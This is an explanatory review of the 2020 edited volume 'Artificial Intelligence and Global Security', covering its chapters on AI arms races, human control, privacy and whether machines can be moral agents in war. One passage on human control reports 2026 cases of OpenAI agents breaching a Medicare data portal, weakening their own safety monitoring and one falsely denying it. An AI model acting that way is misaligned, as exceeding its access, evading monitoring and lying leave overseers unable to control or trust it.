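# "Artificial Intelligence and Global Security" (2020), edited by Yvonne Masakowski

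## What is the book, and who wrote it?

*Artificial Intelligence and Global Security: Future Trends, Threats and Considerations* is a collection of eleven chapters on how artificial intelligence may affect warfare, the ethics of war and, to a lesser extent, civilian life. Yvonne Masakowski, a psychologist at the US Naval War College, edited the book and wrote the opening chapter, which is the longest. Emerald Publishing, an academic press in Bingley, England, released it on 15 July 2020. It has just over 200 pages and costs £77.99 in hardback or as an e-book.

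### The College, the editor and her students

The Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, is a graduate school that has taught since 1884. Its students are mostly mid-career and senior American officers, with some federal civilians. According to the U.S. Naval War College (2023), about 525 students a year finish its resident courses and more than 1,000 finish by distance learning. About 110 students a year come from partner nations to take a master's degree. The faculty consists of about 200 civilians and 100 serving officers.

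Masakowski came to AI from human factors, the study of how people work with machines and how to design machines around human limits. She holds a doctorate in psychology and a master's degree in philosophy from the City University of New York. Before joining the College, she was associate director for human factors in the London office of the Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the Navy, and advised the Strategic Studies Group that served the Navy's most senior officer. At the College, she taught strategic leadership and leader development. By 2020 she had retired from that post and become a research fellow, and she was US chair of a NATO panel on developing leaders for multinational operations.

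Masakowski writes in her preface that the book began in hours of discussion with students, colleagues, scientists and engineers. She then invited colleagues to contribute their expertise and their "speculative theories for future warfare", so the chapters' forecasts may be speculative. The authors and editor state in the front matter that they alone are responsible for the contents, which do not represent the positions of the College, the Navy or the Department of Defense.

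The students she thanks most warmly came from the graduate certificate in Ethics and Emerging Military Technology (EEMT). The College opened it in autumn 2016 with seven students, according to the U.S. Navy's *Naval War College Offers First of its Kind Ethics, Emerging Technology Certificate* (2016). Students take this ten-month elective track alongside their ordinary course, and each writes a paper under a faculty mentor. The College still offered it in July 2026, according to its *NWC Special Program Information for June 2027 graduates* (2026).

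Masakowski supervised EEMT papers on AI, and the book draws on some of them. Her opening chapter cites *A Breach of Trust* (2018), a paper on AI in society and military operations by O'Flanagan, a lieutenant commander in the Navy's Chaplain Corps. It also cites James Peltz, a Department of Energy civilian who later co-wrote chapter 6. Masakowski and Timothy Schultz supervised his EEMT paper.

### Contributors and chapters

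Fifteen people, including the editor, wrote the book. Four of them worked at the College: Masakowski, the military ethicists Timothy Demy and Pauline Shanks Kaurin, and the faculty member Gina Granados Palmer. Palmer had a first degree in mechanical engineering and was writing a doctoral thesis on how books and pictures depicted the end of the Pacific war. James Giordano, a professor of neurology at Georgetown University Medical Center, also held a research fellowship at the College.

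Philosophers and ethicists are the largest group, with seven members counting Giordano, who ran a neuroethics programme. The others are Demy, Shanks Kaurin, Keith Abney of California Polytechnic State University, John Shook of the University at Buffalo, Tibor Solymosi of Westminster College in Pennsylvania, and Casey Hart, who had left academic philosophy for the company Cycorp, where he supplied an AI system with the knowledge it needs to reason about the world.

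Among the contributors, Thomas Choinski of the Naval Undersea Warfare Center had over forty years in engineering, management and innovation, and Peltz managed government research in nuclear science. Imre Porkoláb was a Hungarian brigadier general with tours in Iraq and Afghanistan. William Casebeer had retired from the US Air Force as a lieutenant colonel, managed programmes at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and moved to Scientific Systems Company. Demy had served 27 years as a Navy officer. The futurists were James Canton, who ran the forecasting firm Institute for Global Futures, and Anita Street, Peltz's co-author and a government adviser with thirty years in strategic foresight and related fields.

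Only Porkoláb worked outside the United States. None of the biographies describes a lawyer, although chapter 8 discusses how the law might assign blame for what an AI system does.

| Chapter | First page | Author | Title |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Masakowski | Artificial Intelligence and the Future Global Security Environment |
| 2 | 35 | Choinski | Artificially Intelligent Techniques for the Diffusion and Adoption of Innovation for Crisis Situations |
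| 3 | 53 | Demy | "Something Old, Something New": Reflections on AI and the Just War Tradition |
| 4 | 63 | Abney | Space War and AI |
| 5 | 81 | Casebeer | Building an Artificial Conscience |
| 6 | 95 | Peltz and Street | Artificial Intelligence and Ethical Dilemmas Involving Privacy |
| 7 | 121 | Shanks Kaurin and Hart | Artificial Intelligence and Moral Reasoning |
| 8 | 137 | Shook, Solymosi and Giordano | Ethical Constraints and Contexts of Artificial Intelligent Systems |
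| 9 | 153 | Porkoláb | An AI Enabled NATO Strategic Vision |
| 10 | 167 | Palmer | AI Ethics: Four Key Considerations for a Globally Secure Future |
| 11 | 177 | Canton | Epilogue (ends on page 183) |

Readers need a few terms to follow almost any of these chapters. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action once somebody has activated it. A system with a *human in the loop* needs a person's approval before each action, so such a weapon is not autonomous in this sense. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Masakowski's preface mentions both arrangements together as reasons not to worry for the moment. The second is less reassuring, because if the person is slow or distracted, the system goes ahead instead of waiting for approval.

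A *moral agent* is a being that can act for moral reasons and answer for what it does. A competent adult is a moral agent, unlike a landmine. Chapters 5, 7 and 8 disagree about how to classify AI. The *just war tradition* is the Western body of thought on when it is right to go to war (*jus ad bellum*) and how one may fight (*jus in bello*).

### Innovation, NATO and privacy

Chapters 2, 6 and 9 are less about weapons than about how organisations and citizens take up new technology. "Diffusion and adoption" is the usual term for how an invention spreads from its first users to everyone else. In *Artificially Intelligent Techniques for the Diffusion and Adoption of Innovation*, Choinski (2020) treats this as a human activity that AI can speed up in a crisis, and his abstract lists six ways AI can help.

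AI can match solutions to problems and help people design innovations that will spread. It can identify key roles in a social network, such as the person whose refusal would put everyone else off, and reveal unintended consequences. It can recommend a path from small trial to wide use that accounts for the effects of policy. It can also find trends for a "fast follower", an organisation that lets someone else go first and then quickly copies what worked.

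None of this needs a breakthrough, because Choinski has in mind narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task, with people still making the choices. He concedes that the stability of the data these systems rely on is a difficulty. This seems to me a larger concession than the abstract suggests, because in a crisis last year's records become a poor guide to how people will behave. For example, a map of who influences whom in a hospital system may be out of date within a week of an epidemic's arrival.

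Porkoláb (2020), in *An AI Enabled NATO Strategic Vision for Twenty-First-Century Complex Challenges*, grants that forces which get new technology to their soldiers faster tend to gain an advantage, "unless that technology in turn blinds the organization to alternatives." He therefore argues that NATO needs organisational changes as well as a platform of AI tools. These changes include links between the alliance's parts, faster learning and radically new training, within a framework he calls Mission Command 2.0. In mission command, a commander sets the aim and leaves subordinates to work out how to reach it. The abstract doesn't define the "2.0", but a summary in the book's front matter proposes specific uses of the tools, including machine learning for forecasting, AI to help NATO learn lessons from its operations, and data analysis to find gaps in military capability.

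The organisational half of the argument is older than the AI half. Whole sentences of it appear in *Designing a NATO That Thinks Differently for 21st Century Complex Challenges* (Porkoláb and Zweibelson, 2018). Porkoláb and Zweibelson start by observing that an organisation can handle a familiar problem with familiar procedures. NATO's formal planning process dates from the Cold War and suits a war between industrial states. After 2014 the alliance faced Russia to the east, the Islamic State to the southeast and an unstable Libya, all at once. Its past success became an obstacle because staffs kept using tools that had worked before.

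Porkoláb and Zweibelson then sort military thinking by whether it converges on known kinds of answer or diverges towards new ones, and by whether it follows a structure. NATO has plenty of trained planners, whose thinking is structured and convergent, and occasional mavericks, who diverge without structure. It lacks people trained to look for new answers methodically. The remedy in 2018 was "military design", a family of methods that began in the Israeli army around the turn of the century. Allied Command Transformation, a NATO headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, would teach it in courses of five days or several weeks, and officers would take it back to their own forces.

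The 2020 version makes much the same diagnosis as the 2018 article but adds AI to the title. Neither version gives much evidence for the remedy. The 2018 article lists armies that adopted design, including the American, Australian, Canadian and Dutch, but it does not compare staffs who had the training with staffs who did not. Zweibelson also had a stake in the remedy because he represented the US Joint Special Operations University at a session with NATO's leaders in Norfolk, and the article offers that university's design courses as a model.

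In *A mesterséges intelligencia alkalmazási lehetőségeinek kutatása a haderőben*, a Hungarian survey of military uses of AI, Porkoláb and Négyesi (2019) give a better reason for joining AI to mission command. They report a fear among Chinese experts that AI could make combat too fast for human decisions, and they write that NATO prioritizes research on AI-supported decision-making for this reason. If that happens, a headquarters that insists on approving every step becomes the slowest part of the force. Delegation would help, but it would not by itself keep people in control of the machines.

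Civilians have adopted AI too easily. Peltz and Street (2020) argue in the abstract of *Artificial Intelligence and Ethical Dilemmas Involving Privacy* that people trade personal data for convenience and "free" services under terms they do not understand. Companies profit, and third parties, including the government, obtain the data. The result could be a "digital surrogate", a model of a person that might one day share their thoughts, buying habits and pattern of life with whoever owns the data.

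Peltz had argued much of this in an EEMT paper, *The Algorithm of You* (2018). It describes how phones and apps record purchases, movements and contacts until they form a "digital shadow" of the user. The user agrees to all of this by ticking a box, but the terms are long and vague, and anyone who doesn't want the default of maximum sharing must find and change the settings. One person's consent can also affect other people. Peltz recounts the Golden State Killer case, in which investigators uploaded genetic data to a genealogy website under a fake profile and traced the suspect through his relatives.

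Peltz also says the US government can collect this kind of data, including location records, without a warrant because the user has already disclosed it to a company. That claim was too broad, or became so in June 2018, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* that the government generally needs a warrant for historical phone-location records. The paper's cover form is dated weeks before the ruling.

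Peltz judges the practice by three schools of ethics, which give different answers. Under virtue ethics, which concerns character, a privacy agreement would be a contract of trust. Deontology, the ethics of duty, would require people to opt in rather than opt out, since a person who shares by default has made no real decision. Utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total good, could permit mass collection if abuse were severely punished. Peltz leans towards the medical model of informed consent, in which a signature counts only after the patient has had a chance to understand the treatment. He also supports a variant by the ethicist Catherine Flick, in which a company would state the normal expectations in its terms and ask separately for consent to any departure from them. In his conclusion, he wonders whether consent is the right tool at all. His doubt is fair, because the harm he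 describes falls partly on people who never agreed to the terms.

His military examples vary in quality. He plausibly suggests that an adversary monitoring app traffic could notice when a unit's normally active users all go silent and infer that an operation is near, which would require no exotic technology. His claim that military inoculations leave a "genetic marker" that an enemy could use to identify troops is wrong as it stands, because vaccines leave antibodies, not a mark in the genes.

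The surrogate is the most speculative part. Peltz imagines an impostor who uses a stolen profile to pose as the victim when dealing with the victim's friends and family, but he cites no case of this. Porkoláb and Négyesi describe something similar called "laser phishing", in which a malicious AI system gathers information about a target from social media and uses it for an attack, with bots posing as people. Peltz and Street end their abstract by asking whether the surrogate will itself need protection one day. Peltz's earlier paper gives no reason to think so, because the surrogate there is a tool for use against the person it copies.

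## How do the opening and closing chapters present AI as a security problem?

Masakowski presents AI both as something states must race to master and as a danger to the societies that adopt it. She argues this in the preface and the first eight of chapter 1's 34 pages. According to the book's *Index* (2020), the rest of the chapter covers cyberattacks, autonomy, international perspectives and leaders' decision-making, so she may return there to problems the opening leaves unsolved.

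### From information to dominance

Masakowski begins by forecasting that the next world war will depend less on who fires the first shot than on who controls information. She pictures sensors under the sea, on land, in the air and in space, all feeding data to networks of AI systems that try to make sense of it. AI matters here because no human staff could read everything these sensors collect, and the side that finishes its analysis first can act first.

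She concludes from this that leadership in AI is "the key to achieving global dominance". The leader would shape politics and trade as well as battles. She gives no source when she first makes this claim in the chapter. Four pages later, she writes that an arms race for dominance is under way and cites two of her own works from 2019. The quotation that opens the preface makes the same point and is also hers.

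An advantage in AI would bring dominance only if it lasted, rivals found it hard to copy, and the leading country's forces knew how to use it. Masakowski gives a reason to doubt the last condition. She calls AI "overpromised and underdelivered", and warns that an organisation cannot buy a pound of it to fill a crack like plaster, but must first understand its own problem. If she is right, the country with the best AI may not be the one that gets the most military use out of it.

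She then argues that rivals are already acting. She cites China's State Council and three other works for China's aim to lead the world in AI by 2030. She also describes "intelligentization", a Chinese term for building AI into machines, industry and weapons, such as a locomotive that learns and maintains itself. She gives no source for her paragraph on Russia, which she accuses of using AI to "weaponize information", or for her remark that North Korea has a strategic doctrine on AI. She could have found some support on Russia. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, reports that Vladimir Putin predicted leadership in AI would be key to global dominance, a few months after China's national AI plan of July 2017. That is evidence of what Putin thought, though it doesn't show much about what Russia had built.

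The last step in the argument is that the time to decide will shrink with every technological advance. Masakowski extrapolates this from *Future Smart* (2015), in which Canton, who wrote the epilogue, argued that quantum computing, better batteries and new materials would speed up the impact of AI. She writes that it took about 22 minutes to rally a military response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that there is less time today. She gives no source for the figure and does not say when the 22 minutes began.

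Masakowski concludes that NATO and its partners have "no time to waste" and must invest in systems that predict what adversaries will do. She writes that such systems "will detect intent", again without a source, although her whole recommendation depends on this claim. Satellites can show that a fleet has left port, but it is harder to tell whether its commander means to attack or to hold an exercise, and the commander may not have decided yet.

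### Is China on course to lead?

In 2020 Masakowski judged China "well on its way" to its goal. In late 2026 it was a close second, at least in the quality of its models. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of capability, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven, in data that run to December 2025.

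The gap may have narrowed since then. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. His estimate excludes models that companies have built but not released.

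The Stanford AI Index for 2026 found a gap of only 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). This sounds much smaller than estimates of the lag in time, but the two need not conflict, because the percentage compares scores and the lag is how long the follower takes to reach the leader's score. Where scores rise slowly, a gap of a few percent can take months to close. Caixin Global also reports that the United States led in private investment and number of models (50 to 30), while China led in publications and robots.

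China's deadline is still more than three years away, so it is too early to judge the forecast. "Well on its way" was fair if it meant that China was catching up. The estimates are harder to reconcile with the claim about dominance. The United States has had the best models since 2023 but does not have the control of information "across all domains" that Masakowski expects the leader to gain. She could answer that the lead has been too short to tell, or that armed forces have been slow to use it, but either answer would concede that having the best model is not enough for that control.

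### The court-martial dilemma

Masakowski's students asked whether the military could court-martial an officer for ignoring an AI system's recommendation, or for following one that turns out to be wrong. She leaves the answers to policymakers.

American military law already provides part of an answer. It punishes disobedience of a lawful order or regulation, and it punishes neglect of duty. A recommendation is not an order, so an officer who ignores one is disobedient only if a commander or a regulation requires crews to follow the system's advice. Without such a requirement, the prosecutor would have to show that the officer neglected a duty, as would also be the case if the officer had followed bad advice.

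Suppose a system on a warship labels an approaching aircraft hostile, and the officer on watch has 90 seconds to decide whether to fire. If she holds fire because the aircraft is on a civilian route, and the aircraft then attacks, a court would ask whether her reason was good, given what she knew. If she fires and destroys an airliner, the court would ask whether she had grounds to doubt the label and whether she used the 90 seconds to check it.

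The officer is held to the same legal standard whether she overrules the system or obeys it, but overruling it is riskier for her. If she overrules a system that was right, there is a record that it warned her, whereas if she obeys one that was wrong, she can show the court the same kind of record in her defence. An officer who worries about her career will therefore tend to follow the system, which makes her approval a formality.

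Researchers use "automation bias" for excessive reliance on AI advice and "algorithm aversion" for premature distrust of it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the two tendencies at the US Military Academy and among the general public. It reports that militaries increasingly use AI systems to support decisions, as the United States has in its war against Iran, but that evidence about how armed forces interact with these systems is limited.

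Masakowski wants nations to develop doctrine, rules of engagement, and legal and ethical practices for AI, but she does not say what they should contain. A useful rule would have to specify when a system's advice is binding. It would also have to give officers the system's error rates under different conditions, because otherwise no court could judge whether trusting it was reasonable. Chapters 5, 7 and 8 address whether the machine could bear any blame.

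### Dominance for whom?

Masakowski describes a race in which each nation seeks its own advantage, then writes that global security requires all nations to consider working together. She says they should pool their data to build what she calls global situation awareness, a shared picture of events and threats, but that concerns about sovereignty have so far kept them from doing so. A state that expects its neighbour to use AI for dominance also has little reason to share its data.

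She nearly resolves the problem by narrowing the word "nations". Over two pages, "all nations" become democratic nations, then nations that defend themselves together against future adversaries, and then NATO and its partners. She seems to want superiority for an alliance, which is at least consistent. The allies would still have to share secrets, and she relies on political will for this. Just after asking states to give up some control of their data for safety, she weakens her appeal by quoting Benjamin Franklin against giving up liberty for safety. She dates the line to 1776, but Franklin wrote it in 1755.

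Rivals outside the alliance would have good reason to speed up in response. Masakowski does not discuss an agreement with them in the chapter's opening, perhaps because she expects adversaries to imagine a world without ethical and moral limits and to act accordingly, as she writes in her preface. This is also an assertion, and it would be harmful if wrong, because it rules out an agreement before anyone has tried to reach one.

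### Forecasting intent without watching everyone

To forecast an attack, a system has to learn how people behave before one, which requires records of many people who never attack anyone. Masakowski sees danger in collecting such records. She objects to cameras in public and to Amazon's Alexa in the home, and writes that people have "abdicated" their privacy rights. She quotes Geissler (2019), who compares such monitoring to a Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard can watch any inmate without being seen. Geissler expects the monitoring to spread distrust and fear. Yet six pages earlier, Masakowski gives tracking people's movements during the pandemic as an example of how AI helps in a crisis.

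The problem is worse when attackers are rare. In a city of one million people where ten are planning an attack, a system that classifies 99% of attackers and 99% of innocent people correctly would flag all or nearly all of the ten, along with about 10,000 innocent people. Only about one alarm in a thousand would be right, and the police would have to look more closely at everyone flagged. Masakowski gives no error rate for the systems she recommends.

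Her remedy is to design systems to fit the values and ethics of the society that uses them, but that would not restrain a government that regards constant monitoring as good order. Limiting whose intentions the state may forecast would be a stronger safeguard. Much of the sensor network she describes is for military uses such as tracking another country's submarines, which doesn't require recording people in their homes.

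Her warning about digital cities shows how hard it would be to keep the two apart. In such a city, a network links energy supply, air traffic control, residents and government. Masakowski argues that an adversary could take it over and use it as a command grid for war. She presents the idea as her own and gives no example, but the reasoning is plausible. Cameras that count cars can also find troops, and a system that balances the electricity supply can also be used to cut it off. A city therefore has a military reason to collect less data, as well as privacy reasons. She does not draw this conclusion, though it would have helped her reconcile the two halves of her argument.

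### Human control when time is short

Masakowski wants to keep a human in the loop because, she writes, only people can understand context, such as culture and organisational hierarchy. She cites no source for this claim. She cites Porat and colleagues (2016) for the preface's assurance that people in and on the loop will keep AI safe "for the moment". But a person who must approve each action needs time to do so, and she expects that there will eventually be too little.

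AI could in principle give commanders back some of their time to think. If a commander has ten minutes and her staff needs eight of them for analysis, a system that does the analysis in one minute leaves her nine minutes to think instead of two. But the enemy gets faster too, as Masakowski acknowledges. Once the ten minutes have shrunk to one, a side that waits for a person to decide will act after its opponent.

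Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, compared this with share trading in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Computers trade in milliseconds, too fast for people to step in, and markets have suffered "flash crashes". He asked whether a "flash war" could escalate in the same way. Speed still appeals to the U.S. Naval War College in Newport. In the College's (2026) report on AI workshops, its president, Rear Admiral Darryl Walker, praises AI for helping commanders "move faster and more decisively".

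A partial solution is for people to make some decisions before an attack. Giordano and Annett (2026), in *Controlling Command*, separate a person's position in, on or out of the loop from which tasks the person controls, and they treat timing as a further dimension. Under that scheme, an admiral could decide beforehand what kinds of target a ship's defences may hit, where and for how long, and leave decisions in the final seconds to the machine. A person would no longer approve each shot, so the defences would count as an autonomous weapon, but people would still exercise judgement where there was time. Masakowski makes no such division in the chapter's opening, and she offers no answer for cases in which approval takes longer than the attack.

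The preface's assurance has also proved unreliable outside armed conflict. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves (*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*, Fortune, October 2026). One agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026).

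ABC News (October 2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, reported that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. A person on the loop who watches a system through its monitoring cannot step in if the system has weakened that monitoring. An agent can disable a monitor whether or not it is self-aware, though the preface makes "total self-awareness" the foremost question about whether AI will threaten humanity.

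These agents were not weapons, and a navy could impose stricter controls than a software company does. OpenAI has tightened its own controls. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That may be fast enough for office work, but it is slow for missile defence, and someone must first notice the problem and give the order.

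Governments have meanwhile endorsed human control in principle. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, recalls that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, after Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Voice of America, November 2026, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*). No written statement released after the talks includes this agreement.

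"Involved" is also weaker than "in the loop", because an officer who switches a system on in the morning is involved in what it does that night. Still, according to China's account of the meeting, which Catherine Thorbecke quotes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". An adversary that accepted no limits, like the one the preface describes, might have said the same for show. But a public commitment gives the other side something to negotiate over, which is more than Masakowski expected.

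### Palmer and Canton

The last two chapters ought to show where the contributors' arguments lead, but little of their content is public. Palmer (2020), in *AI Ethics*, draws on the earlier chapters to assess the state of AI and security, and promises "four key considerations for a globally secure future". Neither her abstract nor the book's contents page or index lists them.

The *Index* lists topics from Palmer's chapter. She distinguishes narrow AI from general AI, which could take on any kind of task, and spends about three pages on lethal autonomous weapons. She then turns to ethics and to a "dual-use paradox". Dual-use technology, such as the networks of a digital city, has both civilian and military uses. These topics are probably not the four considerations, because Palmer places those at the end of the chapter, which runs to page 176, and the entries stop at page 173, apart from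 general ones for the whole chapter.

*Epilogue* (Canton, 2020) is seven pages long and has no abstract, and the contents page describes it only as a "Futuristic view" of AI. Canton's earlier forecasts were hopeful. *Technology convergence could prevent war, futurist says* (Paone, 2009) reported his view that rapidly advancing technologies would converge into a "super-intelligence" formidable enough to prevent war. Masakowski drew on Canton's later book for the idea that progress would accelerate, and concluded that each advance would make the world less safe.

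## Can a machine be a moral agent in war, and who answers for what it does?

Masakowski expects war to become too fast for a person to approve each shot. If a weapon then kills the wrong people, somebody should answer for it, and three chapters disagree about how much of that responsibility the machine could bear. William Casebeer believes engineers can and should give machines a conscience. Pauline Shanks Kaurin and Casey Hart regard even the most intelligent machine in war as a tool. John Shook, Tibor Solymosi and James Giordano distinguish faulting a machine from holding it responsible, but they think engineers can program some responsibility into it.

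### Casebeer's artificial conscience

In his abstract in Masakowski's volume, Casebeer asks whether engineers can build or train an AI system that reasons about moral issues and acts on them. An earlier abstract in the front matter mentions only the reasoning. The addition matters because a system that acts on its moral conclusions could refuse to fire, rather than just advise a soldier. Casebeer concludes that an artificial conscience is possible, and that it is "morally required" if autonomous machines are to work fully as soldiers' teammates. This requirement would not apply to an army that wanted machines only as tools.

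The index to Masakowski's volume lists four parts of the conscience, which match a model by the psychologist James Rest. Moral sensitivity means noticing what matters morally in a situation, such as a school beside the target. Moral judgment means working out what one ought to do about it. Moral motivation means putting that conclusion ahead of other aims, such as finishing the mission, and moral skill is the ability to carry it out.

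Casebeer explained the idea at greater length in MINDWORKS's *The Ethics of AI with William Casebeer and Chad Weiss*, a podcast made after he moved to Riverside Research. He said there that moral judgment covers consequences, character and consent, which correspond to the three schools of ethics that Peltz applied to privacy. These can conflict. For example, a strike that saves more people than it kills may still violate the rights of those it kills. Casebeer did not say which consideration should take priority, so whoever builds the conscience would have to decide.

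Casebeer's best example is a machine that receives an order to attack and warns that it might harm ten non-combatants near the target. The overloaded operator had not known about them and is grateful. Such a machine would be valuable, but it would not need a conscience in his full sense. It has to detect the people, recognize that their presence matters and tell the operator, which a good alarm could also do. Casebeer wavered about how far the machine should go. At one point he wanted it to be able to act on moral judgments "even independently of a human", but later he said the purpose was mainly for people and machines to understand each other.

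The chapter spends three pages on objections and replies, but neither the abstract nor the index lists them. In the podcast, Casebeer addressed the objection that only people can be agents, which he traced to Greek philosophy. He replied that tools are becoming "richly and deeply cognitive", so people should analyse what a conscience requires before denying that a robot could have one. That is a fair request, but it doesn't show that a robot could meet the requirements.

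Chad Weiss, an engineer at the company Aptima and the other guest, raised a harder objection: a teammate has a stake in the outcome and shares the consequences of failure, and he doubted that an AI system does either. Casebeer answered that people and machines sometimes reason by the same computational principles, but he granted that machines have no bodies and no need to survive. Weiss's point stands, because a machine could reason as people do without caring about the outcome. His objection weakens the argument from teamwork more than the argument from the ten non-combatants, who would benefit from the warning whether or not the machine cared.

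### A sword that chooses its target

In the abstract of their chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Moral Reasoning*, Shanks Kaurin and Hart (2020) warn that impressive machines tempt people to personify them. They put "making decisions" and "choosing targets" in quotation marks. In their main argument, they set out what a moral agent in war must have and conclude that present AI falls short, with "strong reason to think this will not change soon".

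The abstract does not list the conditions, and the index gives only the topics: what moral reasoning is, what moral agency is, and the "existential" nature of war. Later philosophers have proposed their own conditions. Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, requires "reflexive autonomy", roughly the ability to examine one's own aims and change them, and finds that machines currently lack it. Many philosophers also require consciousness. Semler (2025) argues that the core capacities for moral agency do not depend on consciousness. This would remove one obstacle for machines, but it would not show that any machine has those capacities.

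Shanks Kaurin and Hart also place AI on a continuum with tools that nobody considers agents, such as swords and chariots. Other weapons could be placed between these and AI. An archer cannot steer an arrow once it has left the bow. A landmine goes off when its victim steps on it, long after the soldier who laid it has gone home, and a homing torpedo steers itself towards a sound. Each step puts more distance or machinery between the soldier and the killing, but none obviously makes the tool an agent.

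This argument is weaker than it looks, because small steps can add up to a difference in kind. A baby is not a moral agent but grows into one, without any single day on which the change happens. The continuum does require people like Casebeer to name the feature that makes an AI system different from a torpedo, and he names some. Whether those features are enough depends on the conditions for agency, so the conclusion rests mostly on the main argument.

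### The Cooperating System

In an old abstract for chapter 8, found in the front matter, Shook, Solymosi and Giordano worry that an autonomous system might develop traits nobody gave it and so break the chain of human responsibility. In the version published in Masakowski's volume, they instead argue that an autonomous system will have to weigh benefits, burdens, threats and risks for itself, so people can judge its performance morally, and that engineers can build ethical norms into the rules of thumb that guide it.

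They then distinguish faulting such a system for a misdeed from holding it morally responsible. We can say that a guard dog did wrong in biting the postman without believing that it deserves a trial. They add that engineers could still program "a measure of moral responsibility", and propose a "Cooperating System" through which the machine would take part in the shared ethics of its military or intelligence organisation.

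The index lists two pages on the Cooperating System, after three on community and context. That order suggests a view of morality as something a group practises together, whereas Casebeer places it inside the individual machine. The group view is reasonable, because soldiers learn restraint partly from other soldiers. But a unit's ethos can be bad, and a machine that fitted perfectly into a unit that routinely covered up killings would help to cover them up. The Cooperating System therefore also needs a standard from outside the unit.

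### An autonomous weapon strikes civilians

Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to patrol a stretch of road for two hours and destroy missile launchers. The drone mistakes a convoy of lorries for launchers and, without anyone approving that particular attack, kills 30 people fleeing a nearby town.

For Shanks Kaurin and Hart, the drone is no more responsible than a sword is for a stabbing. Investigators should look at the commander, who may have known that families were using the road, and at the people who designed, tested and approved the drone. If all of them took reasonable care, nobody is to blame, as sometimes happens when a shell goes astray. Philosophers call this a "responsibility gap", and it is hard to accept when the machine picked out the victims. Even then, the drone would not be responsible. Shanks Kaurin and Hart do not say in the abstract how to divide blame among the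 people involved.

Casebeer's four parts would help investigators find the fault. If the drone never detected the families, its sensitivity failed. If it detected them but judged 30 deaths acceptable to hit one launcher, its judgment failed. If it judged that the attack was wrong but carried it out anyway, its motivation failed. If it tried to divert the missile but acted too late, its skill failed.

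Two comparisons Casebeer made in the MINDWORKS podcast imply that people would still have to answer for the deaths in the drone strike. He suggested that future AI systems might deserve "parrot-like status" in the domain of moral agency, well below that of an adult, and a parrot isn't held legally responsible for what it does. He also pointed to corporations as non-human agents that the law already recognises. A court can fine a company because it has money to lose and managers who will try not to lose more, but the drone has neither.

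Shook, Solymosi and Giordano would let investigators fault the drone for breaking its unit's norms. Their Cooperating System would be most useful before the attack, when it could, for example, get the drone to check with headquarters whether people were leaving the town. If the system failed, the organisation that built and relied on it would seem the natural candidate for blame, though they ask in their abstract who is rightly responsible without naming anyone.

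Some of the disagreement is about the word "responsible". A sentry is responsible for a gate because guarding it is his job, and he is responsible for a break-in if he deserves blame for it. A machine can have a job, so it can be responsible in the first sense. If Shook, Solymosi and Giordano mean only this by programming responsibility, Shanks Kaurin and Hart could accept it and still say that only people deserve blame.

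The underlying disagreement is over whether a machine can make a moral judgment. If Casebeer is right that it can, an officer who overrides its warning has rejected a moral judgment, and if Shanks Kaurin and Hart are right that it can't, he has ignored an alarm. He could be blamed in either case. The disagreement matters more when the machine approves an attack, because the officer could then say that a system with a conscience had found nothing wrong. That would make the court-martial dilemma worse. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) considers the most pressing ethical risk to be that commanders may use machines as a pretext for giving up their own responsibility. That risk makes a good case for building Casebeer's warning system but not calling it a conscience.

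### Old rules, new weapons and space

Two rules of the just war tradition apply directly to the convoy. Soldiers must distinguish combatants from civilians (discrimination), and the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military gain (proportionality). In his chapter, Timothy Demy considers whether AI changes such rules. In his abstract in Masakowski's front matter, he asks whether the nature of war is changing or only its weapons. If only the weapons are changing, the old rules apply to AI as they did to the aeroplane.

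Demy (2020), in *Something Old, Something New*, sees great potential in AI for national defence but raises a concern from Johannsen, Solka and Rigsby, three scientists who work in the field. They ask whether anyone should want "a system whose outputs we can neither predict nor explain". Demy adds that speed matters, but so do research priorities, guidelines and strong accountability mechanisms.

A commander who cannot predict what a drone will attack cannot estimate the harm to civilians, so he cannot apply the just war tradition's test of proportionality before releasing it. A separate problem arises if nobody can explain the attack afterwards, because investigators may be unable to tell a reasonable mistake from negligence. Testing can help commanders predict a drone's behaviour even when nobody can explain it. A drone that has confused lorries with launchers twice in 10,000 realistic trials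 is fairly predictable, provided the war resembles the trials.

In his abstract in Masakowski's volume, Keith Abney argues that conflicts will arise in space and that, without settled government there, they may be resolved by force, as is typical of new frontiers. He writes that the ethics of war rests on assumptions from life on Earth, and that the environment of space and robotic fighters with superhuman abilities will upset those assumptions.

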